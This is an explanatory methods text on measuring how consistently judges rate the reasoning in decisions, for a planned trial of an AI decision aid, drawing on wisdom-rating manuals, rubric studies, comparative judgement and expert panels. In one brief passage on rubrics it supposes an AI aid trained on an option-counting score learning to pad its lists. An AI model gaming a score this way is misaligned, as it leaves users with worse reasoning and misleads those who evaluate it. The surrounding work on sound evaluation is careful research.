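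The researcher can identify judges who haven't read the page by asking factual questions about it, such as where the payroll manager's brother lives. Judges should not be removed for disagreeing with the majority or with experts, because on this question that would remove minority values along with careless judges and make agreement look higher than it is. The results should show the full spread of scores beside the average, because an average of 4 from a panel divided between 2s and 6s may describe nobody's opinion.

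## Training raters and writing the rubric

Judges in the job-and-parent trial need to know what separates a 3 from a 5. The form asks how well the payroll manager considered her options. Anna may give a 5 to any page that mentions two options, while Martin may give one only if the page says what each would cost. A rubric states the criteria and describes each score, and training helps the judges interpret it the same way.

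### The Berlin wisdom manual

The closest model for the trial comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and Education in Berlin, where psychologists measured wisdom in people's answers to life problems. *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes the procedure. One of the problems resembles the payroll manager's. Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just finished a business degree and opened her own business when she hears that her son is on his own with two small children. She can give up the business and live with him, or help him pay for childcare. Participants think aloud about what Joyce should consider and do, and raters score the transcripts.

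The procedure starts with five criteria, and a response counts as wise only if it scores high on all of them. The last column of the table shows how the criteria apply to the payroll manager.

| Criterion | What raters look for | What her page might include |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Broad and deep knowledge of human nature and the course of life | Caring for a parent can exhaust the carer |
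| Procedural knowledge | Ways of handling life problems, such as weighing options and taking advice | A comparison of resigning with hiring a carer |
| Life-span contextualism | How age, historical period and personal history affect the problem | What resigning means at her age |
| Value relativism | Awareness that people's values differ, though some may be universal | Her brother may see a child's duty differently |
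| Uncertainty | Accepting that nobody can know everything, and planning for it | What she will do if her savings run out |

Raters score each response from 1 to 7 by how closely it resembles an ideal one, and the manual describes a 1, a 4 and a 7 for each criterion. For procedural knowledge, a response gets a 1 if it compares no options and discusses only one scenario. A 4 requires a few explicit strategies, at least two scenarios and some mention of the other people involved. A 7 requires a detailed discussion of at least two scenarios, or good reasons for presenting only one. The response must also cover goals, means and important missing information.

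Raters then practise on easy material for about five hours. The trainer warns them about leniency, avoiding the ends of the scale, letting one text change the standard for the next, and reading their own attitudes into a response. In the first exercise they rate seven vehicles, from a bicycle to a semi-trailer, on how well each would carry heavy cargo over a long distance. People tend to rank the vehicles because there are also seven scores, so the trainer tells them to compare each vehicle with an ideal one, such as a train or a ship. In the trial, judges who rank pages will give somebody a 7 even if all 200 decisions are poor. Next they rate four fairy tales, once for quality and once for how fantastic they are, and learn that a text can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and that a short text can be better than a long one.

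After that, the raters split into groups of at least two, and each group works on one criterion without hearing about the other four. The raters and the trainer work out what an ideal response to Joyce's problem would contain. They then score three sample transcripts, which the researchers wrote to be poor, middling and good, and discuss where their scores differ from the researchers' scores. Training ends when the raters agree with the researchers' scores and can explain them. Covering all five criteria takes six or seven days.

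The raters score the real transcripts only after calibration. They work independently, without knowing who produced the transcripts or what the study is testing. Staudinger and colleagues suggest another calibration session halfway through a large set.

The trial could adopt most of this. Giving each rater a single criterion prevents a good impression on one criterion from raising the scores on the others, though it requires more raters. Trainers also make sure that raters score only the themes, reasons and options in a response, not the decision it recommends, so that the question of reasoning stays separate from the question of worth.

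Raters calibrated to the researchers' scores finish training only when they agree with the researchers. Their later agreement therefore partly shows that they have learned the researchers' idea of wisdom, and they could agree just as well if that idea were wrong.

### How reliable wisdom ratings are

Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, used this manual to train ten students, two for each criterion. The students rated about 94 Austrians' responses to a question about people who realise that they have not achieved what they once wanted. The correlation between the two raters was 0.72 for procedural knowledge, 0.68 for factual knowledge, 0.61 for value relativism, 0.53 for uncertainty and 0.47 for life-span contextualism. Earlier studies had found higher correlations, and Glück and colleagues suggest that students may be less suited to the task than middle-aged academics.

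By the Spearman–Brown formula, two raters are enough for a reliability of 0.80 on procedural or factual knowledge, but contextualism needs five. The sum of all ten ratings had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.85. The sum is more reliable than a single rating because it combines ten ratings and because people who score high on one criterion tend to score high on the others, so the 0.85 doesn't mean that raters agreed that closely on any one criterion.

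Some of the criteria may measure the same thing. Scores for contextualism and factual knowledge correlated at 0.76. Given how noisy each pair's ratings were, two scores that measured exactly the same quality would have correlated at only about 0.72. The raters on these two criteria apparently responded to much the same feature of the transcripts, although the manual requires that each group not know the other criteria. That feature could be wisdom or something simpler, such as fluency.

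Glück and colleagues could also compare the ratings with outside evidence, because half of the participants had been nominated as particularly wise. The nominees scored 3.17 on average and the others 2.62, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary (p = 0.057). Nominations are also a rough standard, since some nominators knew their nominees much better than others did.

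### Fifteen raters and 64 intelligence reports

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US intelligence community adopted written standards for its analysts' reports, with an office to grade reports against them. An experiment at the University of Melbourne tested how consistently people apply these standards. The 15 raters had completed or were taking a research degree, mostly in the humanities, and had marked essays before. They all scored the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, and each problem came with all the information needed to solve it.

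The rubric had eight criteria, including how well a report described its sources, explained uncertainty, considered alternatives and argued logically. For most criteria, it described in detail four levels, from poor to excellent.

Training took two hours. The raters read the rubric, scored a sample report alone and then agreed on a score in groups of three. The groups compared results and settled on a common reading of the criteria. The raters repeated this with two more samples, and each scored a final sample alone so that the trainer could check the rater's calibration. They then rated the 64 reports over four days under supervision, without discussing them.

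The table shows the reliability of the total score (an ICC for absolute agreement) and the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the single-rater figure.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The predictions are close, but this is a weaker test of the formula than it appears, because the researchers calculated each panel's reliability from how much its own members agreed, using an ICC that, like the formula, assumes independent errors. A stronger test would split the 15 raters into two panels and compare their averages.

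The figure for three raters is also an average over every possible trio. Reliability ranged from roughly 0.42 to 0.80 depending on which three were on the panel, so a researcher who recruits only three raters risks low reliability.

The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the two hours of training helped. The best sign that written standards can help is still the research on capacity, where physicians agreed more once they had specific legal standards. But the Swiss psychiatrists still disagreed widely about claimants' capacity for work after training in a structured method.

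### Finding a bad criterion

One of the eight criteria in the intelligence rubric was whether a report used effective visual information "where appropriate". Leaving this criterion out raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the panel to six would. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one rater's reliability would rise from 0.37 to about 0.51.

A single criterion can distort the totals if raters interpret it differently. Suppose a report has no charts, and Anna and Martin agree on every criterion except the one for charts. Anna decides the report didn't need any and gives it the full 3 points, while Martin gives it 0. The resulting 3-point difference in their totals has nothing to do with how well the writer reasoned.

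To find such a criterion, a researcher can first calculate agreement on each criterion separately. In the Melbourne experiment, the average of all 15 raters' scores was highly reliable on every criterion except the visual one. The researcher can then correlate the scores on each criterion with the total score on the others. If the correlation is low, the scores on that criterion are either mostly noise or measure something different from the rest.

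Two of the eight criteria had low correlations: the visual criterion and "makes accurate judgments and assessments", whose levels described how clear and firm a report's judgments were. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on the criteria rise and fall together, was 0.61 for the whole rubric. It was 0.66 without the visual criterion, 0.64 without the one on judgments, and 0.71 without either.

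These figures alone are a poor reason to drop both criteria. The scores for clear and firm judgments were highly reliable when averaged over the panel, so this criterion probably captured something that the others missed. A reader may well want to know whether a carefully argued report reaches a conclusion. There is a stronger case for dropping the visual criterion, because it failed both tests and the raters didn't think it had much to do with good reasoning.

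Interviews with raters can reveal problems that don't show up in the statistics. In a three-hour discussion afterwards, the Melbourne raters complained that the rubric gave marks for headings and for including a feature, however weak. A report could score highly without answering the question. A writer who tried to explain a probability and got it wrong could lose more marks than one who didn't try. These problems wouldn't lower agreement if all 15 raters applied the rubric in the same way.

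### Judges who did not write the rubric

People who write a rubric share an understanding that they may not have written down, so a better test is to have newcomers apply it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this with standards for AI-written answers about the news. Senior experts evaluated sample answers and explained their reasoning, and a small group turned the explanations into written standards. Two other experts who had not helped write the standards then applied them independently. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 when they sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and 0.69 when they flagged state-controlled sources.

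This is good agreement for newcomers, but the task is much more factual than judging a decision. Anyone can look up whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that source quality has relatively objective markers. The lower figure is probably due to the set containing few state-controlled sources. Alpha for the same question was 0.93 on another set.

Two of their other questions are a little closer to the trial's. The experts judged whether answers to political questions were approximately neutral (alpha 0.72) and, if not, which way they leaned (0.65). They used a flowchart that sorts users' questions by type and gives rules for each type. Under one rule, an answer fails if it refuses a user's request to argue for a position. Someone could reasonably reject that rule, and Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are the only or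 best ones. The alpha of 0.72 therefore shows that two experts can apply a debatable convention fairly consistently. A researcher could get even higher agreement on the payroll manager's page with the rule "a good decision considers at least three options", whether or not that rule is correct.

When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert chose the final label. If reasonable experts differed more deeply, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single label hides ambiguity that may be meaningful. On the worth question, a single label would hide that Anna and Martin have different values, so the trial should keep every judge's score.

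### Who writes the criteria

The criteria described so far apply to every item, but criteria can also be written separately for each case. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, to write criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. They wanted to test how well AI models reason about the dilemmas, whatever conclusion the models reach. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

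In MoReBench, two experts independently checked whether AI responses met the rubric's criteria, and their kappa was 0.75. This doesn't show that philosophers agree about which criteria matter. To measure that, two philosophers would have to write rubrics for the same dilemma without seeing each other's work. In MoReBench, one expert drafted the rubric and another edited it.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote a well-reasoned answer that reached one conclusion, and other experts wrote one that reached the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty dilemmas can't rule out a small bias, but the check takes little work and suits the trial well. Somebody could write one excellent page that ends in resignation and another that ends in staying, and see whether the rubric scores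 them alike.

The same result shows that answers experts had written to be good scored well below the perfect score of 1. This may be partly because they were only about 500 words long. The rubrics may also have required points that a good answer could leave out.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that many of MoReBench's scoring criteria break the benchmark's own rule. Under that rule, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and should not depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had a language model, GPT-5.4, check 11,450 of the criteria and rewrite those that broke the rule, and a second model reviewed the rewrites. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. With the new wording, the average score of 13 AI models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8 points.

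Neither figure shows how bad the original rubrics were, because language models decided which criteria broke the rule, and Zhu and Lazar chose GPT-5.4 for being the strictest of the three judges they compared. Scores would also rise if the new criteria were easier to meet. There is some sign that they were, because the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, met slightly more of the rewritten positive criteria than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. Zhu and Lazar take such results as evidence that small models know a lot about ethics, but the rewritten criteria may also be so easy to meet that they don't distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

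Their comparison of matched criteria is more convincing. They found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher and an AI model had written criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, and scored the same response against both. Responses met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%. The philosophers often put several demands into one criterion, such as "suitable and humane". A response that meets only one of two demands fails the criterion, and raters may also disagree about whether half is enough. In the trial, "considers a kind and affordable carer" should therefore be split into two criteria.

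Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers raised. On 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many of these points as the philosophers'. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio of the models compared, but it also helped to identify the points, which may have favored its own rubrics. Many of the models' extra points concerned how to present an argument, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers more often raised effects on careers and relationships, which are what is at stake for the payroll manager.

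For the trial, it would be sensible for a few people to draft criteria separately before they compare notes. The group should include someone who gave up work to care for a parent and someone who decided not to. A language model could suggest more criteria, and the group could remove any that a good page might reasonably leave out. For example, they would remove "Asks her brother to pay half", because the brother may have no money.

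### Comparing pages in pairs

In paired comparison, also called comparative judgement, judges read two pages and say which is better reasoned, instead of scoring each on a scale. The novices and experts did this with teams' arguments. The method removes differences in strictness, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can both prefer the same page.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each page a value θ, and the probability that a judge prefers page i to page j depends only on the difference:

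P(i preferred to j) = exp(θᵢ − θⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If 30 judges compare pages by a payroll manager, a nurse and a driver, and 20 of them prefer the payroll manager's page to the nurse's, the odds in its favor are 2 to 1. If the nurse's page is preferred to the driver's by the same margin, the model multiplies the two odds and predicts that the payroll manager's page will be preferred to the driver's by 4 to 1, or by 24 judges out of 30. If that happens, the model fits exactly, with values of 0.69 for the payroll manager's page, 0 for the nurse's and −0.69 for the driver's (only the differences matter, and each gap is the natural logarithm of 2). Multiplying odds in this way also lets the model place two pages on the same scale when nobody has compared them directly.

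If the payroll manager's page beat the driver's only 15 times, the three results would not fit on one scale. The judges might be focusing on money in one comparison and on family in another.

The usual index of reliability is the scale separation reliability:

SSR = (variance of the estimated values − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated values

In the example, the variance is 0.48 and the average squared standard error is about 0.04, so the index is (0.48 − 0.04) / 0.48, or about 0.92. It estimates the share of the variance between pages that comes from real differences rather than measurement error.

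*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a survey of 16 exercises in which the index ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than is usual for essays marked with a rubric. This is partly because judges see each item many times, whereas an essay may get only one or two markers.

The index can also be too high when a computer chooses the pairs adaptively, as Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) report in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. Adaptive methods typically match pages that seem close in quality, since comparing a very good page with a very bad one provides little information. If judges toss coins to compare eight equally good pages, four pages have a win after one round, and the computer pairs them with one another. By the third round one page may have won every time, always against pages with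 records as good as its own. The model treats each of these as a win over a strong page and moves the lucky page further up. That page is then seldom compared with a low-ranked one, which could correct the mistake. Chance therefore spreads the values out, and the index is too high because much of that spread is treated as real. Choosing the pairs at random is safest.

Crompvoets and colleagues add that the index can be too high when raters apply different standards, as they are likely to do on the worth question. Even a correct index applies only to the group that judged. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which school students and teachers compared reports of a chemistry experiment. The index was 0.89 for the students and 0.87 for the teachers, but the students valued factual recall and the teachers valued scientific explanation.

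Another difficulty is that comparing pages can take many more judgments than scoring them. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41 comparisons per item, though they say the number depends partly on how many items there are and how much they differ. For 200 pages, this means 4,100 comparisons, since each involves two pages. Scoring every page with seven judges would take 1,400 ratings. Each comparison can be quicker than a rating. In the chemistry study, a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. At those speeds, the comparisons would still take about 38 hours and the scoring about 20.

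Supporters of the method say that people compare better than they score, and that a rubric may describe an idea literally but miss its intent. Kelly and colleagues reply that the evidence presented for the first claim is thin, and that it is hard to explain an item's result without a rubric. Comparisons also can't show whether any page is good enough, because one page will rank highest even if all of them are bad. This matters less for the trial, because judges can show whether the aided group reasoned better if they compare pages from both groups in one pool.

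### What a rubric can leave out

The main objection to rubrics is that they can increase agreement by leaving out what matters. Raters who only count the options on each page will agree almost perfectly, but the payroll manager could list five options without ever asking her father what he wants. An AI aid trained to raise that score would learn to produce longer lists.

Judges without a rubric also leave things out, each according to private habits that nobody can inspect. That is a good reason to have a rubric, but it doesn't show that any particular rubric covers the right things. The usual way of improving a rubric makes this problem worse, because researchers revise or delete the criteria on which judges disagree, and these may be the criteria that require the most judgment. For example, it is much harder for judges to agree on whether a person listened to her father than on whether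 she mentioned her pension.

A researcher can check the rubric by having a second panel read the same pages without it and give each a single score for how well the person reasoned. If both panels' averages have a reliability of 0.80, their scores could correlate at no more than about 0.80 even if they measured the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then imply a true correlation of only about 0.62. The researcher should read the pages on which the panels differ most, because the second panel may have been responding to good prose, or it may have noticed something that the rubric omits.

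The researcher can also test whether the rubric rewards bad reasoning by having raters score two specially written pages. One meets every criterion but rests on a plainly foolish argument, and the other is thoughtful but written as one untidy paragraph. If the foolish page scores higher, the rubric needs another criterion, even if adding it lowers agreement. Any report of the trial should list the criteria the researcher dropped and give the agreement figures with and without them.

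## Letting the judges discuss

Even with a good rubric, Anna may give the payroll manager's page a 6 for reasoning while Martin gives it a 3. The researcher can average the two scores, or the judges can discuss the page. After the discussion, they can each score it again in private or agree on one score, called a consensus verdict.

Independent scores show how far judges agree when nobody has influenced them. Discussion can help each judge catch something they missed. A consensus verdict produces a single label but leaves no disagreement to measure. If Anna and Martin jointly report a 5, nobody can tell whether both believed it or they compromised between different scores.

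### Agreement within and across pairs

Judges usually agree more after they have talked, but other judges may not reach the same verdict. In one experiment, 13 physicians carried out 741 reviews of the records of 95 hospital patients. Each patient had suffered a severe adverse event linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. The physicians first rated alone how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care leading up to it had been. Then they discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

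The researchers calculated reliability in two ways. Within-pair reliability compares the two physicians who took part in the same discussion, and across-pair reliability compares physicians from different pairs.

| Rating | Within pairs, before | Within pairs, after | Across pairs, before | Across pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the event | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

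For quality of care, discussion brought partners much closer together but hardly changed how well they agreed with anyone else. The researchers called the improvement illusory. It could also badly mislead someone planning a panel. If they put the agreement between partners, 0.58, into the Spearman–Brown formula, three reviewers per record seem enough for a reliability of 0.80. With the agreement between reviewers from different pairs, 0.17, the formula gives 20 reviewers, each from a different pair.

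The same figures suggest that the average score of two physicians who had never worked together would have been at least as reliable as that of a pair who had talked. If two partners' scores correlate at w, and scores from different pairs correlate at a, the averages of two pairs correlate at a / ((1 + w)/2). For pairs who had discussed the record, this is 0.17 / 0.79, or 0.22. For physicians who rated alone and had no shared history, both correlations are 0.14, which gives 0.14 / 0.57, or 0.25. Averaging gains little once partners agree, because the second score mostly repeats the first.

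Partners already rated records more alike than other physicians did before discussing them (0.35 against 0.14). The researchers suggest that people who work in pairs learn to rate like each other. Raters who calibrate together on practice items may do the same.

In an invented example, Anna and Martin discuss four pages, and Ruth and Omar discuss the same four in a different room. In each pair, the more confident judge persuades the other.

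| Page | Anna, Martin: before | Anna, Martin: after | Ruth, Omar: before | Ruth, Omar: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll manager | 6, 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Nurse | 5, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Driver | 4, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 4 | 7, 7 |
| Teacher | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 1 | 4, 4 |

Partners started three points apart on every page and ended with identical scores. But the average gap between judges in different pairs stayed at 1.5 points. After the discussions, the pairs matched exactly on two pages and differed by three points on the other two. The payroll manager's score, for example, was a 6 or a 3 depending on which pair discussed her page.

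### The same grants in four panels

Larger groups can even move further apart. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (*Your comments are meaner than your score*, 2017) recruited 42 scientists for four mock panels of the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real grant applications. Before each panel met, three of its reviewers scored each of its applications from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half with the best scores.

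Discussion raised the average alpha among reviewers in the same panel from 0.09 to 0.55. Between panels, alpha fell from 0.23 to 0.10, and the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores for an application grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. There is no sign that the panels converged, though the wider gap could be due to chance (p = 0.051), since only 12 applications came up in more than one panel.

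The transcripts help to explain why. In two panels, the reviewers of the same application started with an average score of 3. In one panel, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. After the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, one reviewer moved to a 5 and the other two immediately followed. In the other panel, the reviewers' average stayed at 3. The official scale attaches only an adjective to each number, and Pier and colleagues argue that each panel works out for itself what the numbers mean. More detailed descriptions of each score might reduce this drift, though their study didn't test that.

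Discussion may change fewer final decisions than these scores suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

### Rating, meeting and rating again

In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, judges rate privately, hold a discussion, and then rate privately again. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institution, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the 1980s to measure how often physicians perform procedures that patients don't need. They later extended it to necessary procedures that patients don't get.

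*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how a panel of experts, often nine, rates a medical procedure. The panel receives a review of the evidence and a list of hundreds or thousands of detailed scenarios. One might describe a patient with two diseased arteries, a low surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. At home, each expert rates the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The experts then meet for a day or two. They see how the panel's ratings are spread, discuss the scenarios on which they differ, and rate everything again individually.

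The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding, so the moderator doesn't press for consensus. For example, if experts are picturing different patients, the panel can split one scenario into two.

The final classification also preserves disagreement. A procedure is normally classified as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. But under the usual rule for nine experts, a procedure is uncertain whatever its median if at least three experts rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. For example, a procedure rated 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 is classified as uncertain despite its median of 7, though a panel that had to reach a consensus might well have called it appropriate.

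Agreement rises between the rounds. In a Canadian panel described in *Coronary Angiography and Revascularization* (Naylor, McGlynn and colleagues, 1994), it rose from 38% to 64% for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and from 43% to 54% for procedures that restore blood flow to the heart. Naylor and colleagues warned against forcing a consensus where judges still disagreed, and recommended treating that disagreement as a sign that the procedure's value was uncertain.

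McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist consistency in the assessment of medical appropriateness*, studied a Dutch panel of 12 heart specialists. They counted agreement when at least nine of the 12 ratings fell in the same third of the scale. When the panel compared angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) with drug treatment, agreement rose after discussion from 43% to 62% of 1,084 scenarios. But the classification stayed the same for 89% of the scenarios, and none switched between appropriate and inappropriate.

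Each specialist changed between 3.5% and 17.9% of their ratings by three points or more. Some of these changes moved a rating from the appropriate range to the inappropriate range, or the reverse. McDonnell and colleagues reasoned that such a large change probably corrects a mistake or follows a change in a definition, while a smaller one probably reflects a change of opinion. If so, part of the extra agreement came from correcting errors. But rating the scenarios a second time could also have led people to reconsider, even without discussion, and all 12 specialists attended the same meeting. Neither the Canadian nor the Dutch figures show whether another panel would have reached the same conclusions.

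### Repeating the panel

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this directly by setting up three nine-member panels for each of two procedures, coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removing the womb). They chose the members at random, within specialties, from experts nominated by medical societies. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios separately.

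| What the panels had to identify | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate revascularization (overuse) | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Inappropriate hysterectomy (overuse) | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |
| Necessary revascularization (underuse) | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |

The panels agreed on about 95% of scenarios for inappropriate revascularization, but kappa was only 0.52, which implies that they called very few scenarios inappropriate. Case mix affects kappa for panels as it does for individual judges. Fitch and colleagues conclude that the method is probably most reliable where the evidence is strong, as it is for revascularization. The raw agreement on overuse supports this, but the kappas for revascularization and hysterectomy were almost identical. No panel rated when hysterectomy was necessary, so the two procedures can't be compared on that judgment.

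Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means that twice as many cases were inappropriate by one panel's criteria as by another's. The share classified as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that such criteria can help compare populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

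Meeting in person may not be essential. In *Reliability of Clinical Guideline Development Using Mail-Only versus In-Person Expert Panels*, Washington and colleagues compared three in-person panels for each procedure with a fourth that worked only by mail. Kappa between the two methods was 0.57 for overuse of revascularization, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of revascularization. The mail panel matched the in-person panels about as well as those panels matched one another.

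Results for cataract surgery were less encouraging. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999), a panel of mixed specialties that met in person classified 92% of 1,020 real cases as appropriate. A similarly mixed panel that worked by mail classified 70% as appropriate and 26% as uncertain. The meeting may have cleared up misunderstandings or pushed people towards a shared answer. With only one panel of each kind, the difference could also come from the individuals on them.

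Testing whether a panel's verdict is reproducible therefore requires a second panel that never hears the first one's discussion. Agreement among the first panel's members after discussion is not a substitute. The second panel should have the same professional mix, because the mix itself can affect the ratings. In the cataract study, a panel of only eye specialists called 0.4% of the scenarios inappropriate, while the two mixed panels called about 7% inappropriate. A recent study plan, *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth*, includes this kind of check by running two panels online and comparing their final results.

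### What discussion can correct

Discussion is most useful when one judge has noticed something that the others missed. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two separate panels of three radiologists looked for six conditions in 1,100 chest X-rays. The radiologists first read each image alone, then exchanged anonymous written comments within their panel for up to two rounds. The table compares agreement between the two panels' majority votes before discussion with agreement between their verdicts afterwards.

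| Condition | Alpha between panels, before | Alpha between panels, after |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cloudy areas in the lungs | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.33 |

These are gains in agreement between panels, so they can't come simply from colleagues giving in to one another. A subtle fracture is easy to miss, but radiologists quickly accept it once somebody points it out. On one image, the majority saw a normal heart until the dissenting reader measured it. Discussion helped less when radiologists could all see a shadow but disagreed about what it was. In one case, the two panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and came to opposite conclusions.

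Even for fractures, the researchers did not need the discussion. When they counted a fracture as present if at least one of the three readers had marked it, the alpha between panels was 0.75.

Reviewers of research also seem to point out flaws that their colleagues missed. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated the strength of each study's design. Their agreement before discussion was low, with an alpha of 0.16. After discussion, their consensus rating matched the lowest of the three individual ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six. The paper presents this as strong evidence that discussion identifies problems better than independent review. That is plausible, because one serious flaw can ruin a design. But a group that always gave in to its harshest member would produce the same pattern,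 and no second group reviewed the studies.

Judges could have both kinds of disagreement about the payroll manager's page. If Martin overlooked the sentence about her savings, Anna can point to it, and a member of any other panel could do the same. Whether three years of savings is enough is a matter of judgment, and two panels could easily reach different answers.

### Discussion in the job-and-parent trial

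Each judge in the trial should first score all their assigned pages alone, and the researcher should keep those scores. If two reasoning scores for a page differ by three or more points, the judges could exchange anonymous notes about what the page says, without revealing their scores, and then rescore it privately. The same procedure works for finding factual mistakes. Judges should also give their reasons, since these may reveal a gap in the rubric even if nobody changes a score.

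The judges don't need to discuss whether her preference is worth having, because a compromise score would only hide the difference between Anna's values and Martin's.

If judges do discuss pages, the researcher should count groups as well as people, because twelve judges who talk in three groups of four provide closer to three independent opinions than twelve. Each group should read as many pages from participants who had the AI aid as from those who did not. Otherwise, a group that became stricter through discussion could make the aid look better or worse than it is. A second panel should follow the same procedure on about 100 of the pages. The researcher should report how closely the two panels' final scores match, along with how closely the judges agreed before any discussion.

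## Finding out why judges disagree

Suppose Anna and Martin have exchanged notes about the payroll manager's page, and Anna still gives her reasoning a 6 while Martin gives it a 3. Martin may be stricter with everyone. He may care more than Anna does about something on this page, such as the missing price of a paid carer. Or he may have read it late on a Friday and would give it a 5 on Monday. The researcher would respond differently to each explanation, but can't tell from the two scores which is right.

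### Level, pattern and occasion

In *Noise*, a 2021 book about variability in professional judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish these possibilities using the example of two courtroom judges who each sentence the same ten offenders.

- A level difference is a difference in overall strictness: one judge's average sentence is longer.
- A pattern difference is a difference in how the judges rank the cases. One may be especially hard on repeat offenders, and the other on people who hurt a vulnerable victim.
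- An occasion difference is a difference between one day and another. The same judge would give the same offender a different sentence when tired or in a hurry.

Sibony and Sunstein consider pattern differences the largest of the three in many cases, and attribute them to people's values, preferences and tastes. The book's word for all three is "noise", meaning unwanted variability. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one must be wrong. Nobody has shown that Anna or Martin must be wrong, so "difference" is a safer word for a panel like theirs.

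Even a difference in level can have two explanations. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that people who give low ratings on average may think less of what they are rating, or may use the scale differently. Martin's low scores could mean that he thinks most people decide badly, or that he rates an ordinary decision 3 while Anna rates it 5.

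*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), an article for cancer specialists, gives the book's formula for combining the parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The squared terms are variances, so they add up. This formula counts occasion differences as part of pattern noise, so a researcher has to separate the two to find out why judges disagree.

### Asking the same judge twice

Single ratings leave pattern and occasion differences together in the ICC's remainder, so some judges have to rate some pages again.

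The table shows two invented panels that look identical until the judges repeat their ratings.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance: items | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of variance: level | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of variance: stable pattern | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Share of variance: occasion | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of a judge with himself or herself | 0.76 | 0.41 |

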